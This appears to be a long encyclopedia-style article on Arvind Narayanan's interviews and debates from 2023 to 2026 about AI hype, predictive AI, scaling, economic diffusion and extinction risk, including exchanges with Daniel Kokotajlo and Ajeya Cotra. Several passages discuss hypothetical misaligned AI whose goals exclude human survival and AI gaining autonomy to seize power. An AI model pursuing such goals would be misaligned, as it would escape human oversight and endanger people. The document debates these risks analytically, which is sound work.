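# Arvind Narayanan's interviews and talks on AI hype and risk, 2023–2026

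## Interviews on "AI Snake Oil" and first answers on extinction risk, 2023–2024

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University who studies how well artificial intelligence works and what happens when institutions rely on it. In 2024 he also directed the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote *AI Snake Oil* with his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor, and Princeton University Press published it on 24 September 2024. They use "snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work, and the book is meant to help readers tell it from AI that does. In an interview with Tech Policy Press that week, Narayanan called himself a techno-optimist, and Kapoor added that a peer reviewer had criticised them for taking any position on the future (Hendrix, 2024).

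In 2025 the two published an essay, "AI as Normal Technology". According to the notice for a talk Narayanan gave on it at Harvard, Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay opposes utopian and dystopian visions alike and holds that even transformative effects of AI will unfold slowly. Narayanan has defended both texts before radio hosts, other researchers and, twice, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI who thinks a catastrophe more likely than not. Their second meeting, on the Limitless Podcast, was a moderated debate. His main appearances since 2023 are these:

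| Date | Programme | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Semafor | Written interview, with Kapoor | Snake oil, disinformation, existential risk |
| 29 September 2024 | Tech Policy Press | Podcast interview, with Kapoor | The book, content moderation |
| 11 November 2024 | Undark, "Entanglements" | Podcast conversation with Kokotajlo | Extinction risk and timelines |
| 27 November 2024 | WBUR, "On Point" | Radio interview | Predictive and generative AI |
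| 17 April 2025 | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Talk | The essay |
| 4 June 2025 | Limitless | Debate with Kokotajlo | Whether AI is a normal technology |
| August 2025 | Electronic Frontier Foundation podcast | Interview | AI hype and useful AI |
| 18 March 2026 | "Factually!" | Podcast interview | Self-improving AI, reliability and jobs |
| 9 July 2026 | International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | Keynote lecture | The same field, for machine-learning researchers |

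### Why predictive AI is the target

Software for screening job applicants prompted Narayanan's criticism. In WBUR's *The big promises — and hidden challenges — of AI*, he described the sales pitch. A personnel department has perhaps a thousand applications for one post. Each applicant uploads a video of about thirty seconds, often about hobbies rather than work. The software extracts features from the applicant's face, posture and speech and relates them to the performance reviews that earlier applicants later received. It then produces a personality profile and a guess at how well the person will do the job.

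In a talk at MIT in April 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post, he showed one of these profiles, in which the software had labelled the applicant a "change agent" and given a score of 8.98. He also said that an investigative journalist had uploaded copies of one video, one of them with a bookshelf digitally added to the background, and received radically different scores. Glasses had the same effect. Narayanan did not have this evidence in 2019, when he first called such products elaborate random number generators, also at MIT. He argued then that no known method could do what the vendors promised and that none of them had published data. The bookshelf result is better evidence because a video's background has no bearing on how well the applicant would do the job.

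Hiring software is an example of what he and Kapoor call predictive AI, which forecasts what a person will do, such as reoffend or succeed in a job, so that an institution can make a decision about them. Meghna Chakrabarti, the host of "On Point", objected that a system trained on biased human judgments might amplify the bias it was meant to remove. Narayanan partly defended the companies, saying they can adjust the output so that the share of women among those selected matches the share among applicants. But he said that even a random number generator is easy to make unbiased, and he was bothered that the hiring decision would still be arbitrary.

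She also asked what predictive AI is good for. He gave the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a limited budget for replacing lead water pipes, so researchers built a model to choose which houses to dig under. That model works much better than the hiring tools, which Narayanan explains by saying that it reconstructs lost records of pipes laid fifty years ago rather than predicting the future. Whether a defendant will commit a crime next year is not yet settled, so no amount of data contains the answer.

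In the MIT talk, Narayanan gave an AUC below 70 percent for the best risk-scoring tools that courts use to help decide who waits for trial in jail. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing would give 50 percent. "Slightly better than a coin flip" is a harsh description of a tool that ranks nearly seven in ten such pairs correctly, and the comparison that matters for a court is with a judge working unaided. On "On Point", Narayanan compared tools with judges on bias but not on accuracy. He said the data record arrests rather than crimes, so the tool replaces the biases of judges with the biases of policing.

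Narayanan does not reject all predictive AI. Banks have to estimate the risk of default, and he thinks prediction is the best option they have. Chakrabarti played a clip about a tool that helps social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which families to investigate, and she clearly expected him to condemn it. But he knew some of the builders and thought they had done the job as well as anyone could. He worried more about a child-welfare system that may respond to a high score by taking the child away.

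Narayanan is less critical of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. He and his co-author use it heavily, above all for programming. In *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’* (Matsakis, 2023), an interview for Semafor, he distinguished snake oil, which does not work at all, from generative AI, which sometimes fails to live up to its hype. He objects to how companies release it. He told Chakrabarti that it is like handing the public a buzzsaw without saying what it is for, and lawyers then file briefs full of invented citations. The company DoNotPay offered a million dollars to any attorney who would argue before the Supreme Court with its "robot lawyer" speaking through an earpiece. The court bans electronic devices, and Narayanan saw no evidence that the robot lawyer existed.

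Hendrix asked Narayanan, in effect, why anyone buys the bad products, and he answered that broken AI appeals to broken institutions. A personnel department with too many applications gets a shortlist and an excuse for it, even if the shortlist is random. Hendrix also asked why AI could not take over content moderation, and Narayanan gave the example of a famous Vietnam War photograph that Facebook removed. Facebook's staff had discussed that image and decided against it, though many people, including Narayanan, had assumed that a clumsy classifier had detected only nudity. A better classifier would have enforced the same decision.

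### The "tower of fallacies"

A year before the interviews about the book, Matsakis asked the pair about wealthy donors who were funding the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Narayanan called the argument for urgent action a "tower of fallacies". He said it rested on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. In 2024 he used that term to mean AI able to automate any economically valuable task. He said people who expected AGI soon were extrapolating the gains from ever larger models, and that scaling had "already basically stopped yielding dividends".

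Narayanan dismissed the idea of rogue AI as an extrapolation from purely theoretical examples. He argued that people would use powerful AI to do harm before any AI developed its own aims, so companies should be fixing the security holes that let outsiders hack or trick today's models. He also thought the proposed remedies would concentrate power in a few AI companies, which would increase every risk, including extinction. The foundation Open Philanthropy had spent over $200 million on AI existential risk in about five years, and Kapoor thought this funding partly selected for researchers who were already concerned about it.

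Most of these arguments don't change the probability of extinction. Kapoor's point is a reason to give less weight to the number of worried researchers, and the point about power is an objection to certain policies. Misuse could come first and something worse could still follow. The case against extinction risk therefore depends mainly on scaling, and Narayanan's position on scaling changed within about a year. By August 2024, in 20VC's *AI Scaling Myths, The Core Bottlenecks in AI Today* (2024), he was disputing the narrower idea that more computing power brings equal and continual improvement. In October, in *Interviewing Arvind Narayanan on making sense of AI hype*, he told the researcher Nathan Lambert that scaling would keep making models better, but that "better" was a limited notion which does not readily turn into useful work. Lambert largely agreed with this claim, which is easier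 to defend than the one Narayanan made to Semafor.

Liron Shapira, whose podcast Doom Debates exists to spread alarm about extinction by AI, replied to the 20VC interview within two days. In *Arvind Narayanan's Makes AI Sound Normal*, Shapira (2024) criticized Narayanan's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, his account of the limits of current models and his expectation that AI will become a commodity. According to a summary in the newsletter One Cerebral, *If compute is not the answer in AI, what is?*, Narayanan saw AI as a tool that can help an attacker find security holes, not as a weapon itself. He also compared AGI, according to the same summary, to a mountain on which every step up reveals obstacles that the climber could not see from below.

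### The exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo

The journalist Brooke Borel interviewed Kokotajlo and Narayanan separately for Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* and then put them in conversation. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He estimated a 20 percent chance that AI would kill everyone, about a 70 percent chance that it would cause some catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

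His fear is about alignment, which means training a model so that its goals and behaviour match what its makers intend. Training, not a programmer, produces a neural network's inner workings, and researchers cannot yet interpret them. If alignment fails, people may end up with a very capable system whose goals do not include human survival. He said humans have driven many species extinct in much the same way, as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

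Kokotajlo described a path to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. In his scenario, AI writes the code for AI research within a few years but still lacks "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running, so companies train it for that too. Research then goes at least ten times faster, and superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task, arrives less than a year after the first milestone. He said that he is wrong if 2030 arrives without superintelligence.

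Borel had asked Narayanan whether AI will kill us all, and he had said no. When Kokotajlo later asked for his odds on AGI by 2029 or 2030, Narayanan said at most 1 percent, and added that someone could more easily talk him down to one in a million than up to 50 percent. A month before that episode appeared, he had told Lambert that he "totally" agreed with having high error bars on where AI agents were leading. That much uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 1 percent.

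He had several reasons for the number. One was that people have wrongly forecast imminent AGI for 70 years. In the late 1950s the *New York Times* reported claims that computers would soon walk, talk and be conscious. But these failed forecasts alone do not justify an estimate as low as 1 percent. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard but crude way to turn such a record into a forecast, puts the chance of a first success in the next *k* years, after *n* years without one, at *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). With *n* = 70 and *k* = 6, for 2025 to 2030, that is 6/77, or about 8 percent. Narayanan's estimate therefore also depends on his stronger argument, that the early systems were the wrong kind of system altogether and that today's may be too.

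Narayanan used stacked S-curves to explain why each generation makes the mistake. A technology improves slowly, then rapidly, then levels off, until a new approach starts the next curve. During the rapid stage, people expect the improvement to continue forever. Narayanan thought language models were nearing the top of their curve because companies had already trained them on all the data on the internet. He may be right about how progress goes, but the pattern doesn't predict when the next curve will start, and one may already have begun. Lambert had suggested that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made the trends harder to read.

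#### Chess with a different rook

Narayanan also said that language models play chess reasonably well because billions of recorded games are online. If the rule for how the rook moves changed, he said, a human player could adapt, but a language model would be "categorically incapable" of doing so.

He had some support for this at the time. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) swapped the places of knights and bishops and asked models whether 400 four-move openings were legal. Half were legal only on the normal board and half only on the altered one, so a model reciting ordinary chess would fail. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarizes the results over 11 altered tasks, saying that the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that transferred badly. This is a serious weakness but not categorical incapacity.

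Later studies of chess have had mixed results. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a small model, similar in design to a language model, on chess alone. It still chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, and it adapted its basic strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, though programs that search ahead still beat it. General-purpose models played even ordinary chess poorly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 and rated OpenAI's o3, on a low reasoning setting, at 758 Elo, about a beginner's level. In *Game Arena* (2026), where models play one another, all of them favoured the Sicilian Defence as an opening, so the researchers had to add a variant to find out how well the models adapt early in a game.

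ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, is the closest current test of what Narayanan was talking about. It puts a model into small video games without telling it the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions and has to work out the rest. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time, and 100 percent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they do. The best verified score was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent by July.

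Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose sharply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history as it plays. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99 percent on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September on games withheld from the public, using a standard set-up that let it carry notes forward. In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter from its provider.

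Narayanan's example exaggerated a real limitation of the models of 2024, but it was wrong as a claim about what language models can ever do. They now discover rules that nobody has told them, which is harder than adjusting to a new rook. He also told Borel that chatbots do not learn in real time from their users, and that claim has held up better. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the model's weights never change, and all the adapting happens in the notes and programs around it.

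#### From AI research to everything else

Narayanan conceded a good deal on the point most relevant to Kokotajlo's story, the gap between automating AI research and automating other work. He saw a "nontrivial chance" that AI research would be automated within five or ten years. He said current systems were "crap" at it, but he thought it was among the most automatable kinds of work and nowhere near as complex as being a doctor. He told Lambert that a few years earlier he had thought it obvious that recursive self-improvement would amount to AGI. Now he saw a very big gap between self-improvement and AGI, and thought self-improvement was the relatively easy part.

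GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but lawyers still could not hand it their work. Narayanan attributed this gap to knowledge that nobody has written down. He said that much professional skill is more like riding a bicycle and exists in people's heads and in the relationships between them, so AI can acquire it only by being deployed and making mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that automated researchers would invent systems that learn on the job as fast as people do. Narayanan thought this was possible but unlikely. The slow spread of AI through the economy became the centre of his argument in 2025.

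Kokotajlo's answer narrows the gap but does not close it, because a fast learner still needs somewhere to learn. Narayanan had also given Lambert a reason to think parts of the gap are already small. His group took AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and more than doubled its performance at reproducing published research results with a couple of person-days of work. He said that much effort is nothing compared with the benefit of automating a whole line of work. If so, his "thousands of professions" include many that would take little work to automate, at least where the knowledge is written down.

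There is also a problem with his arithmetic. Narayanan reached his tiny figure by saying that many things must happen, each "independently unlikely", but Kokotajlo's whole claim is that the first step makes the others likelier. Four independent steps at 10 percent each come to one in ten thousand. If the first stays at 10 percent and the other three then follow at 50 percent each, the total is 1.25 percent, which is over Narayanan's ceiling. A figure of one in a million is right only if the steps stay improbable even after AI research has been automated, and Narayanan asserted this more than he argued for it.

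"We'll see who's right," said Kokotajlo, but the end of 2027 will show this only up to a point. If it passes without AGI, that will favour Narayanan's view over Kokotajlo's by a factor of only about two, because Kokotajlo himself gave that outcome even odds. If AGI comes by then, that will favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least fifty.

#### Alignment and transparency

Narayanan and Kokotajlo were closer on alignment than one would expect from their numbers. Narayanan was glad that people worked on it and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but he did not want society's safety to depend on either. He argued that other people's brains are black boxes too, and we protect ourselves by putting locks on our doors. He added that defenders do not control the models their adversaries use. Kokotajlo accepted much of this for the period before AGI, when AI is a tool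 and what matters is who has it. Borel suggested that alignment becomes more important after AGI. Kokotajlo agreed, but Narayanan said that if we are ever relying on alignment to keep us safe, "then we've already lost".

Kokotajlo liked that, and wondered aloud whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards. Narayanan instead proposed withholding from AI systems the autonomy that would let them seize power, an idea he developed in the debates of 2025. But his own remark about adversaries counts against this proposal, since someone who can't control how a rival trains a model can't control how much autonomy the rival gives it either.

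Kokotajlo and Narayanan agreed on the need for transparency. Kokotajlo wanted laws requiring companies to keep the public and the government informed of their progress towards AGI, without revealing their algorithms. Narayanan said he strongly supported such rules because they would also help against the dangers he worried about. The two may have had different information in mind, however. In the Semafor interview, Kapoor had asked for figures on use, such as how often people turn to ChatGPT for medical advice and how often it defames someone, modelled on Facebook's quarterly reports on hate speech. A regulator would learn little from those figures about how close a company was to automating its own research. Narayanan thought it would be easier to win international support for transparency than for a UN-style body controlling AI development, and Kokotajlo expected no major international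 agreement until the world was already in a huge crisis.

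## How fast AI changes the economy: talks and interviews of 2025

In 2024 Narayanan had argued against Kokotajlo that AI would spread slowly through the economy. "AI as Normal Technology", which he and Kapoor published on 15 April 2025, developed this into a general theory. Two days later he presented the essay at Harvard and described it briefly at MIT. The Berkman Klein Center advertised the Harvard talk as distinguishing AI methods, AI applications and AI adoption, which he thinks move at different speeds. In July he gave a fuller version to development economists in Washington, which is transcribed in the World Bank's *ABCDE 2025* (2025). He said he hoped they would find his argument obvious. He was arguing against technologists who expect superintelligence within a few years, and he said that even the more modest of them predict growth of 10 percent a year.

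### Four stages

The usual account of how a general-purpose technology spreads has three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. He used software engineering as his example throughout because few occupations have adopted AI faster.

Invention is the improvement of the language models. Innovation turns a model into a product, in this case a code editor with AI built in. Narayanan said computer scientists were still arguing over whether programmers should type commands to it or work through a graphical interface. In early adoption, people find out what the product is good for. They were already making small apps by describing them to a model, but he said editing huge corporate code bases with AI was "not going well so far". He also mentioned a study in which programmers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them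 down.

Adaptation, the fourth stage, had not begun. Today a software company writes one program and thousands of clients adjust their work to it. If AI makes code very cheap to produce, that arrangement no longer makes sense. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in August 2025 that developers might instead work with each client and generate software on the spot for one company, one team or even one person. The whole industry would have to reorganize, and he expects that to take decades however fast the models improve.

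His World Bank slides give each stage its own yardstick and its own obstacles:

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Product innovation | Trials comparing people with and without the tool | Products that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | Surveys of users | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

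Narayanan's main historical precedent is the electrification of factories. On the podcast of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, he said factories took several decades to replace steam with electricity in a useful way. Owners had to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line before they benefited from electricity, and this was harder than the engineering.

Narayanan uses self-driving cars to illustrate a second kind of delay, in which slow adoption holds back the technology itself. A company makes a car reliable enough to drive 100 miles, uses the data from those miles to make it reliable for 1,000, and so on, with each tenfold step taking a couple of years. He thinks language models have entered the same cycle because they have learned most of what they can from the internet. At MIT, the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that the knowledge they still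 lack is tacit, meaning the unwritten professional skill that Narayanan had stressed in 2024. Narayanan agreed completely, according to The Singju Post's transcript, and expected models to acquire it one sector at a time. He also expected new knowledge to come slowly, because much of medicine and economic policy relies on large experiments on people, and nobody will let an AI run those unsupervised.

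The comparison with self-driving cars fits software, his own example, less well than it fits medicine. A self-driving car gathers data only by driving, where mistakes can kill, but a program can fail a test in seconds and usually harms nobody, so feedback can come much faster. That leaves reorganization as the reason to expect change in software to take decades, and here he offered the economists mostly an intuition, describing the transformation and hoping it was "intuitively clear" that it was a few decades away.

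Han Sheng Chia of the Center for Global Development asked the panel why they might be wrong, and whether superintelligence could transform the world overnight after all. Narayanan instead talked about how advertising had bloated the web and might do the same to AI. Catherine Tucker, a management professor at MIT, answered that she and Narayanan might both be underestimating how much processes would change. She gave the example of ride-hailing apps, which did far more than replace taxi dispatchers.

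Narayanan accepts that AI may one day do most of the tasks people now do at a computer. He told EFF that work would then consist mainly of supervising AI, much as crane operators supervise machines far stronger than themselves. He doesn't think automating a job's tasks eliminates the job, and he cites radiology as evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since hired 55 percent more of them while using over 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to the British magazine Prospect. Narayanan could not name a task at which radiologists still beat AI. He concluded that the hardest parts of a job to automate lie between its tasks, and that economists miss them when they break the job into a list of tasks.

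### Forty percent of adults

Narayanan wanted the economists to distrust the headline figure that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI. It came from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), the first nationally representative American survey on the subject. He objected to the press coverage, not the paper, because the 40 percent included people who used ChatGPT only once a week for something as minor as a limerick. On the same slide, he noted that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work hours and raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

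The second range is the first multiplied by 25 percent, the median gain in task productivity across five randomized studies. Bick and colleagues warned that results from small studies may not carry over to the whole economy, so the productivity figure is an illustration rather than a measurement.

Other results from the same survey fit his argument less well. In August 2024, 24 percent of employed people used generative AI at work at least weekly, and nearly 11 percent used it every workday. Two years after ChatGPT's release, overall adoption stood at 39.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the internet two years after its commercial opening and for personal computers after three years. But the lead over computers came from use at home. At work, generative AI and the personal computer spread at about the same rate, which is roughly what his theory would predict.

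In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how long they use it and for what. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that they had been wrong to attribute the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, and now thought it had a real cause. Internet users in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. The two thought this made diffusion only slightly faster.

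Narayanan's favourite statistic that summer was how few people used reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. He told O'Reilly that, nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users chose one on a given day. He took this as proof that users' habits are the real bottleneck. But the figures predate GPT-5, which OpenAI had released shortly before the interview and which decides for the user when to reason. The guide reports that use of reasoning rose dramatically with it. This change to the product removed the need for users to learn when to choose a reasoning model, so at least some of the delay he attributes to human habits is a design problem, which companies can fix quickly.

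### Ajeya Cotra's objection

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, made the most probing challenge to the argument about real-world data in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan that *Asterisk* published in April 2025. She began by restating his view that developers must wait for an AI to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures, and that people may not want to be the guinea pigs. Narayanan accepted this with one correction. He said engineers won't always have to program the odd cases by hand, because AI can learn them, but it will often have to learn them inside real organizations doing real work.

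Cotra asked what happens if a model gets good at learning. A company could train it on games, code and other simulated work, where data is easy to generate. Perhaps ten million attempts at video games would cut the number of real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000, so the limit would still exist but would hardly slow anyone down.

Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against him. He said the best evidence would be any real-world skill developed wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping would be "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. His assessment would also change significantly if a general assistant in 2025 or 2026 could send email and book flights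 out of the box, well enough that he'd want to use it.

He doubted that any of this was close. He had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. He said he tests new models by playing rock-paper-scissors and letting the model go first, so he always wins. When he asks why he keeps winning, a model may congratulate him on reading robot minds. OpenAI's o3-mini noticed that he was countering its moves but was still confused about whose turn it was. He thought better reasoning would not make up for such a poor grasp of context, though an experiment could change his mind.

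Cotra, by contrast, suspected that agents are unreliable because they lack one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once those abilities reach human level, agents might become reliable in many fields at once, without separate work on each job. Narayanan replied that a long delay was the most likely outcome but "not logically required". This is a large concession because it makes the speed limit a forecast about how research will go, and his record on such forecasts is mixed, as with scaling in 2023.

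Cotra also pointed out that Narayanan was describing how long AI takes to reach the last hospital and law firm, while she was worried about where it would first have explosive effects, including among criminals, who would not wait for regulators. Narayanan responded that he thought cybersecurity was in fairly good shape and pandemic defence in terrible shape, with or without AI. Cotra then asked him to suppose that a trial showed AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather screen orders for the materials than stop AI development. Pressed further, he said some version of a pause could be justified if the evidence were compelling and attackers could not simply use an equally good open model.

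Cotra hoped AI would turn out to need huge amounts of data for each separate job, because harms would then appear first in small forms that people could learn to handle. She said this would ease her worry, though she named no single result that would end it. To find out, she wanted information from inside AI companies, including their own productivity trials and how much authority they were handing to AI. Narayanan said it would "substantially change" his views if AI systems there were leading teams and moving large sums of money. That is not quite consistent with his prediction earlier in the conversation that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

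By the end, Cotra and Narayanan agreed on transparency but still disagreed about transfer. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model could learn a new language from a phrasebook, but Cotra had seen such a study and found it unsatisfying because it did not aim at real fluency. His group was also trying transfer experiments on OpenAI's o3, though he reported no results. Cotra got more out of the exchange, since Narayanan came away with a list of results that would count against his view, while she had nothing so definite. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 settle only part of their question. They show that models can work out unfamiliar games, but not whether practice at games carries over to things like weddings and lawsuits.

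### A bubble, and who removes the brakes

The economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean discussed why Narayanan's timetable is awkward for investors in the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*. They mentioned an OpenAI test released the week before, which dates the recording to about the start of October 2025. Zingales said that AI-related capital spending had added 1.1 percentage points to American growth in the first half of that year.

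Narayanan said he did not know whether the spending on AI was a bubble. He thought the hopes behind it might well be sound but impossible to fulfil in the two or three years that matter to investors, especially as AI chips lose their value quickly. The bubble could burst, and people could still end up using most of the promised applications over the next couple of decades. That would resemble the dot-com crash, since much of what investors in the 1990s expected people to do online is now routine. He added that there were also many differences. After Narayanan left, McLean gave the example of Pets.com, the most famous casualty of that crash, which was worth about $300 million at its peak, while Nvidia was worth $4.56 trillion.

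Zingales pressed him harder on regulation. Narayanan had cited the rules on medical devices and malpractice as a reason for calm, and said nobody could get away with abolishing them. Zingales called this "wishful thinking". He said some people in Silicon Valley want to abolish them, and if those people believe AGI is near, hearing that regulation slows AI down gives them a reason to attack regulation. Narayanan answered that his book argues for more regulation, that the deregulators were not close to winning, and that if they did win it would be "a democracy problem" more than an AI problem.

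That answer concedes part of the forecast, because if laws are one of the things that slow AI down, a prediction of decades is partly a prediction about politics, and he can't treat politics as a separate subject. The hosts reached a similar view after he left. McLean worried that AI was creeping in "through the back door", where no institution would stop it, and that comparing it with electricity was false comfort. Zingales agreed, though he also said that Narayanan's writing had changed his mind a bit.

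### Is "normal" the right word?

The comparison with electricity also leads readers to question the word "normal" in the title. Narayanan told Cotra that we are "definitely headed for" a world in which chief executives may have to leave high-level strategy to AI because their competitors do. He expects that to take decades, but few people would call the result normal. The writer in Prospect was deeply sympathetic to the argument but still worried about the word. At the World Bank, the economist Daniel Björkegren said that "every technology seems normal in retrospect", including those that were quite destabilizing at the time.

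Narayanan and Kapoor had tried to prevent this in the essay's opening lines by counting electricity and the internet as normal. In the September guide, they went further and wrote that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They cited the distress some people suffer after long conversations with chatbots as an effect that had surprised most observers. They conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but kept "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception to everything people know about technology. They said they were proposing to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

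This clarifies the word but makes the claim harder to test. The guide calls the thesis "almost tautological" to those who share it, and reduces it to the idea that a long chain of causes lies between a better model and its effects on society. Kokotajlo could accept that and still expect the effects to come quickly. The forecast that they will take decades is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence. The guide also says that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make readers more sceptical of the thesis, although Narayanan had given Cotra several examples of breakthroughs that would. By the same reasoning, disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with him, yet Zingales cited it as one a few weeks later.

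The emphasis also shifted toward prescription, which adoption figures cannot refute. In April the essay called its thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. By September it was "as much a prescription as a prediction", and on Capitalisn't Narayanan called it "a prescription more than a prediction".

In the guide, dated 9 September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also announced that they were renaming their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*. They said the essay had become the most influential thing either had done, so they would spend less time on the present and near-term effects of AI and more on the medium term. They planned to expand the essay into a book for 2027. Narayanan still discussed present uses of AI, and the video interviews that score job applicants came up again on Capitalisn't.

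### Later figures on use and productivity

In a later version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, with data from late 2024, Bick and his colleagues raised their estimate of the share of work hours that AI assists to between 1 and 5 percent. Workers reported saving time equal to 1.4 percent of all work hours. Users alone reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, from October 2025. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the workforce uses the tools.

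If workers turned all the saved time into output, 1.4 percent would be above the top of the range on Narayanan's slide, only two years after ChatGPT. It is still far below the 10 percent a year he was arguing against. The figure also relies on workers' own estimates of the time they saved, and the programmers he described to the World Bank had been wrong in theirs.

By September 2026, researchers had moved from asking how many people use AI to asking what they use it for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe the tools as "rapidly diffusing into workplaces", which counts against Narayanan's view that adoption is slow. But they still treat the effect on productivity, wages and employment as a central question, and his forecast that economic change will take decades depends more on that effect than on the number of users.

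## Debates on superintelligence and loss of control, 2025

On the Limitless Podcast in June 2025, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan what happens once AI has learned to do AI research. Cotra had earlier asked him how fast AI can learn. Kokotajlo was then running a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and in April he and his colleagues had published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. By coincidence, it came out two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology", and the press soon presented the two as opposing views.

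Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that such a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives people specific hypotheses to argue about. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. By the time of the debate, he would have aimed for 2028 instead.

The scenario follows the path Kokotajlo described in 2024, from automated coding through automated research to superintelligence, which arrives by the end of 2027. A million copies of the AI think about 50 times as fast as people and need less data to learn. The economy changes in 2028, and Kokotajlo expected full automation to take about a year rather than 20.

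In the scenario, AI research runs at 25 times the human pace once AI is slightly better than the best human researchers. Kokotajlo said this figure came from "hasty back-of-the-envelope calculations". His team asked researchers at AI companies how much their work would slow down with less computing power. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person does a month of thinking in a day, but its chips can still run only a day's worth of experiments, so it is like a company working at 30 times the speed with a thirtieth of the computing power. This method alone gives 25 only if such a cut slows research by a factor of 1.2, which seems far too little. The team also looked for savings throughout the research process, and these presumably account for much of the speed-up.

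Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to give an alternative scenario and say where it would first diverge from Kokotajlo's. Narayanan said that 2027 would look more or less like 2025 and that change would take decades. In Hard Fork's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT* (2025), he had guessed that people who use AI would increase their use from about three hours per working week to five. He would not write a scenario, because any single one would be a sample from a very broad range of possible futures.

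Kokotajlo replied that he also expected 2027 to look much like 2025, because in his scenario the rapid progress stays inside the AI companies until 2028. So an ordinary-looking 2027 won't settle the argument. Progress in AI itself is a better early test. A reader of the AI Futures Project's review of its forecasts for 2025 reported that progress on the quantitative measures had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted.

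Narayanan and Kokotajlo disagreed about what 2030 would look like. Narayanan expected some jobs to change radically, perhaps with massive displacement, but he did not foresee large-scale job replacement. He thought AI would disrupt education, art and personal relationships sooner than the labour market. Kokotajlo thought the world would probably be "utterly radically transformed", with robots building mines and chip factories in special economic zones. He thought that if he was wrong, the most likely reason would be that automated AI research had never really got going.

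### Chess, writing and rockets

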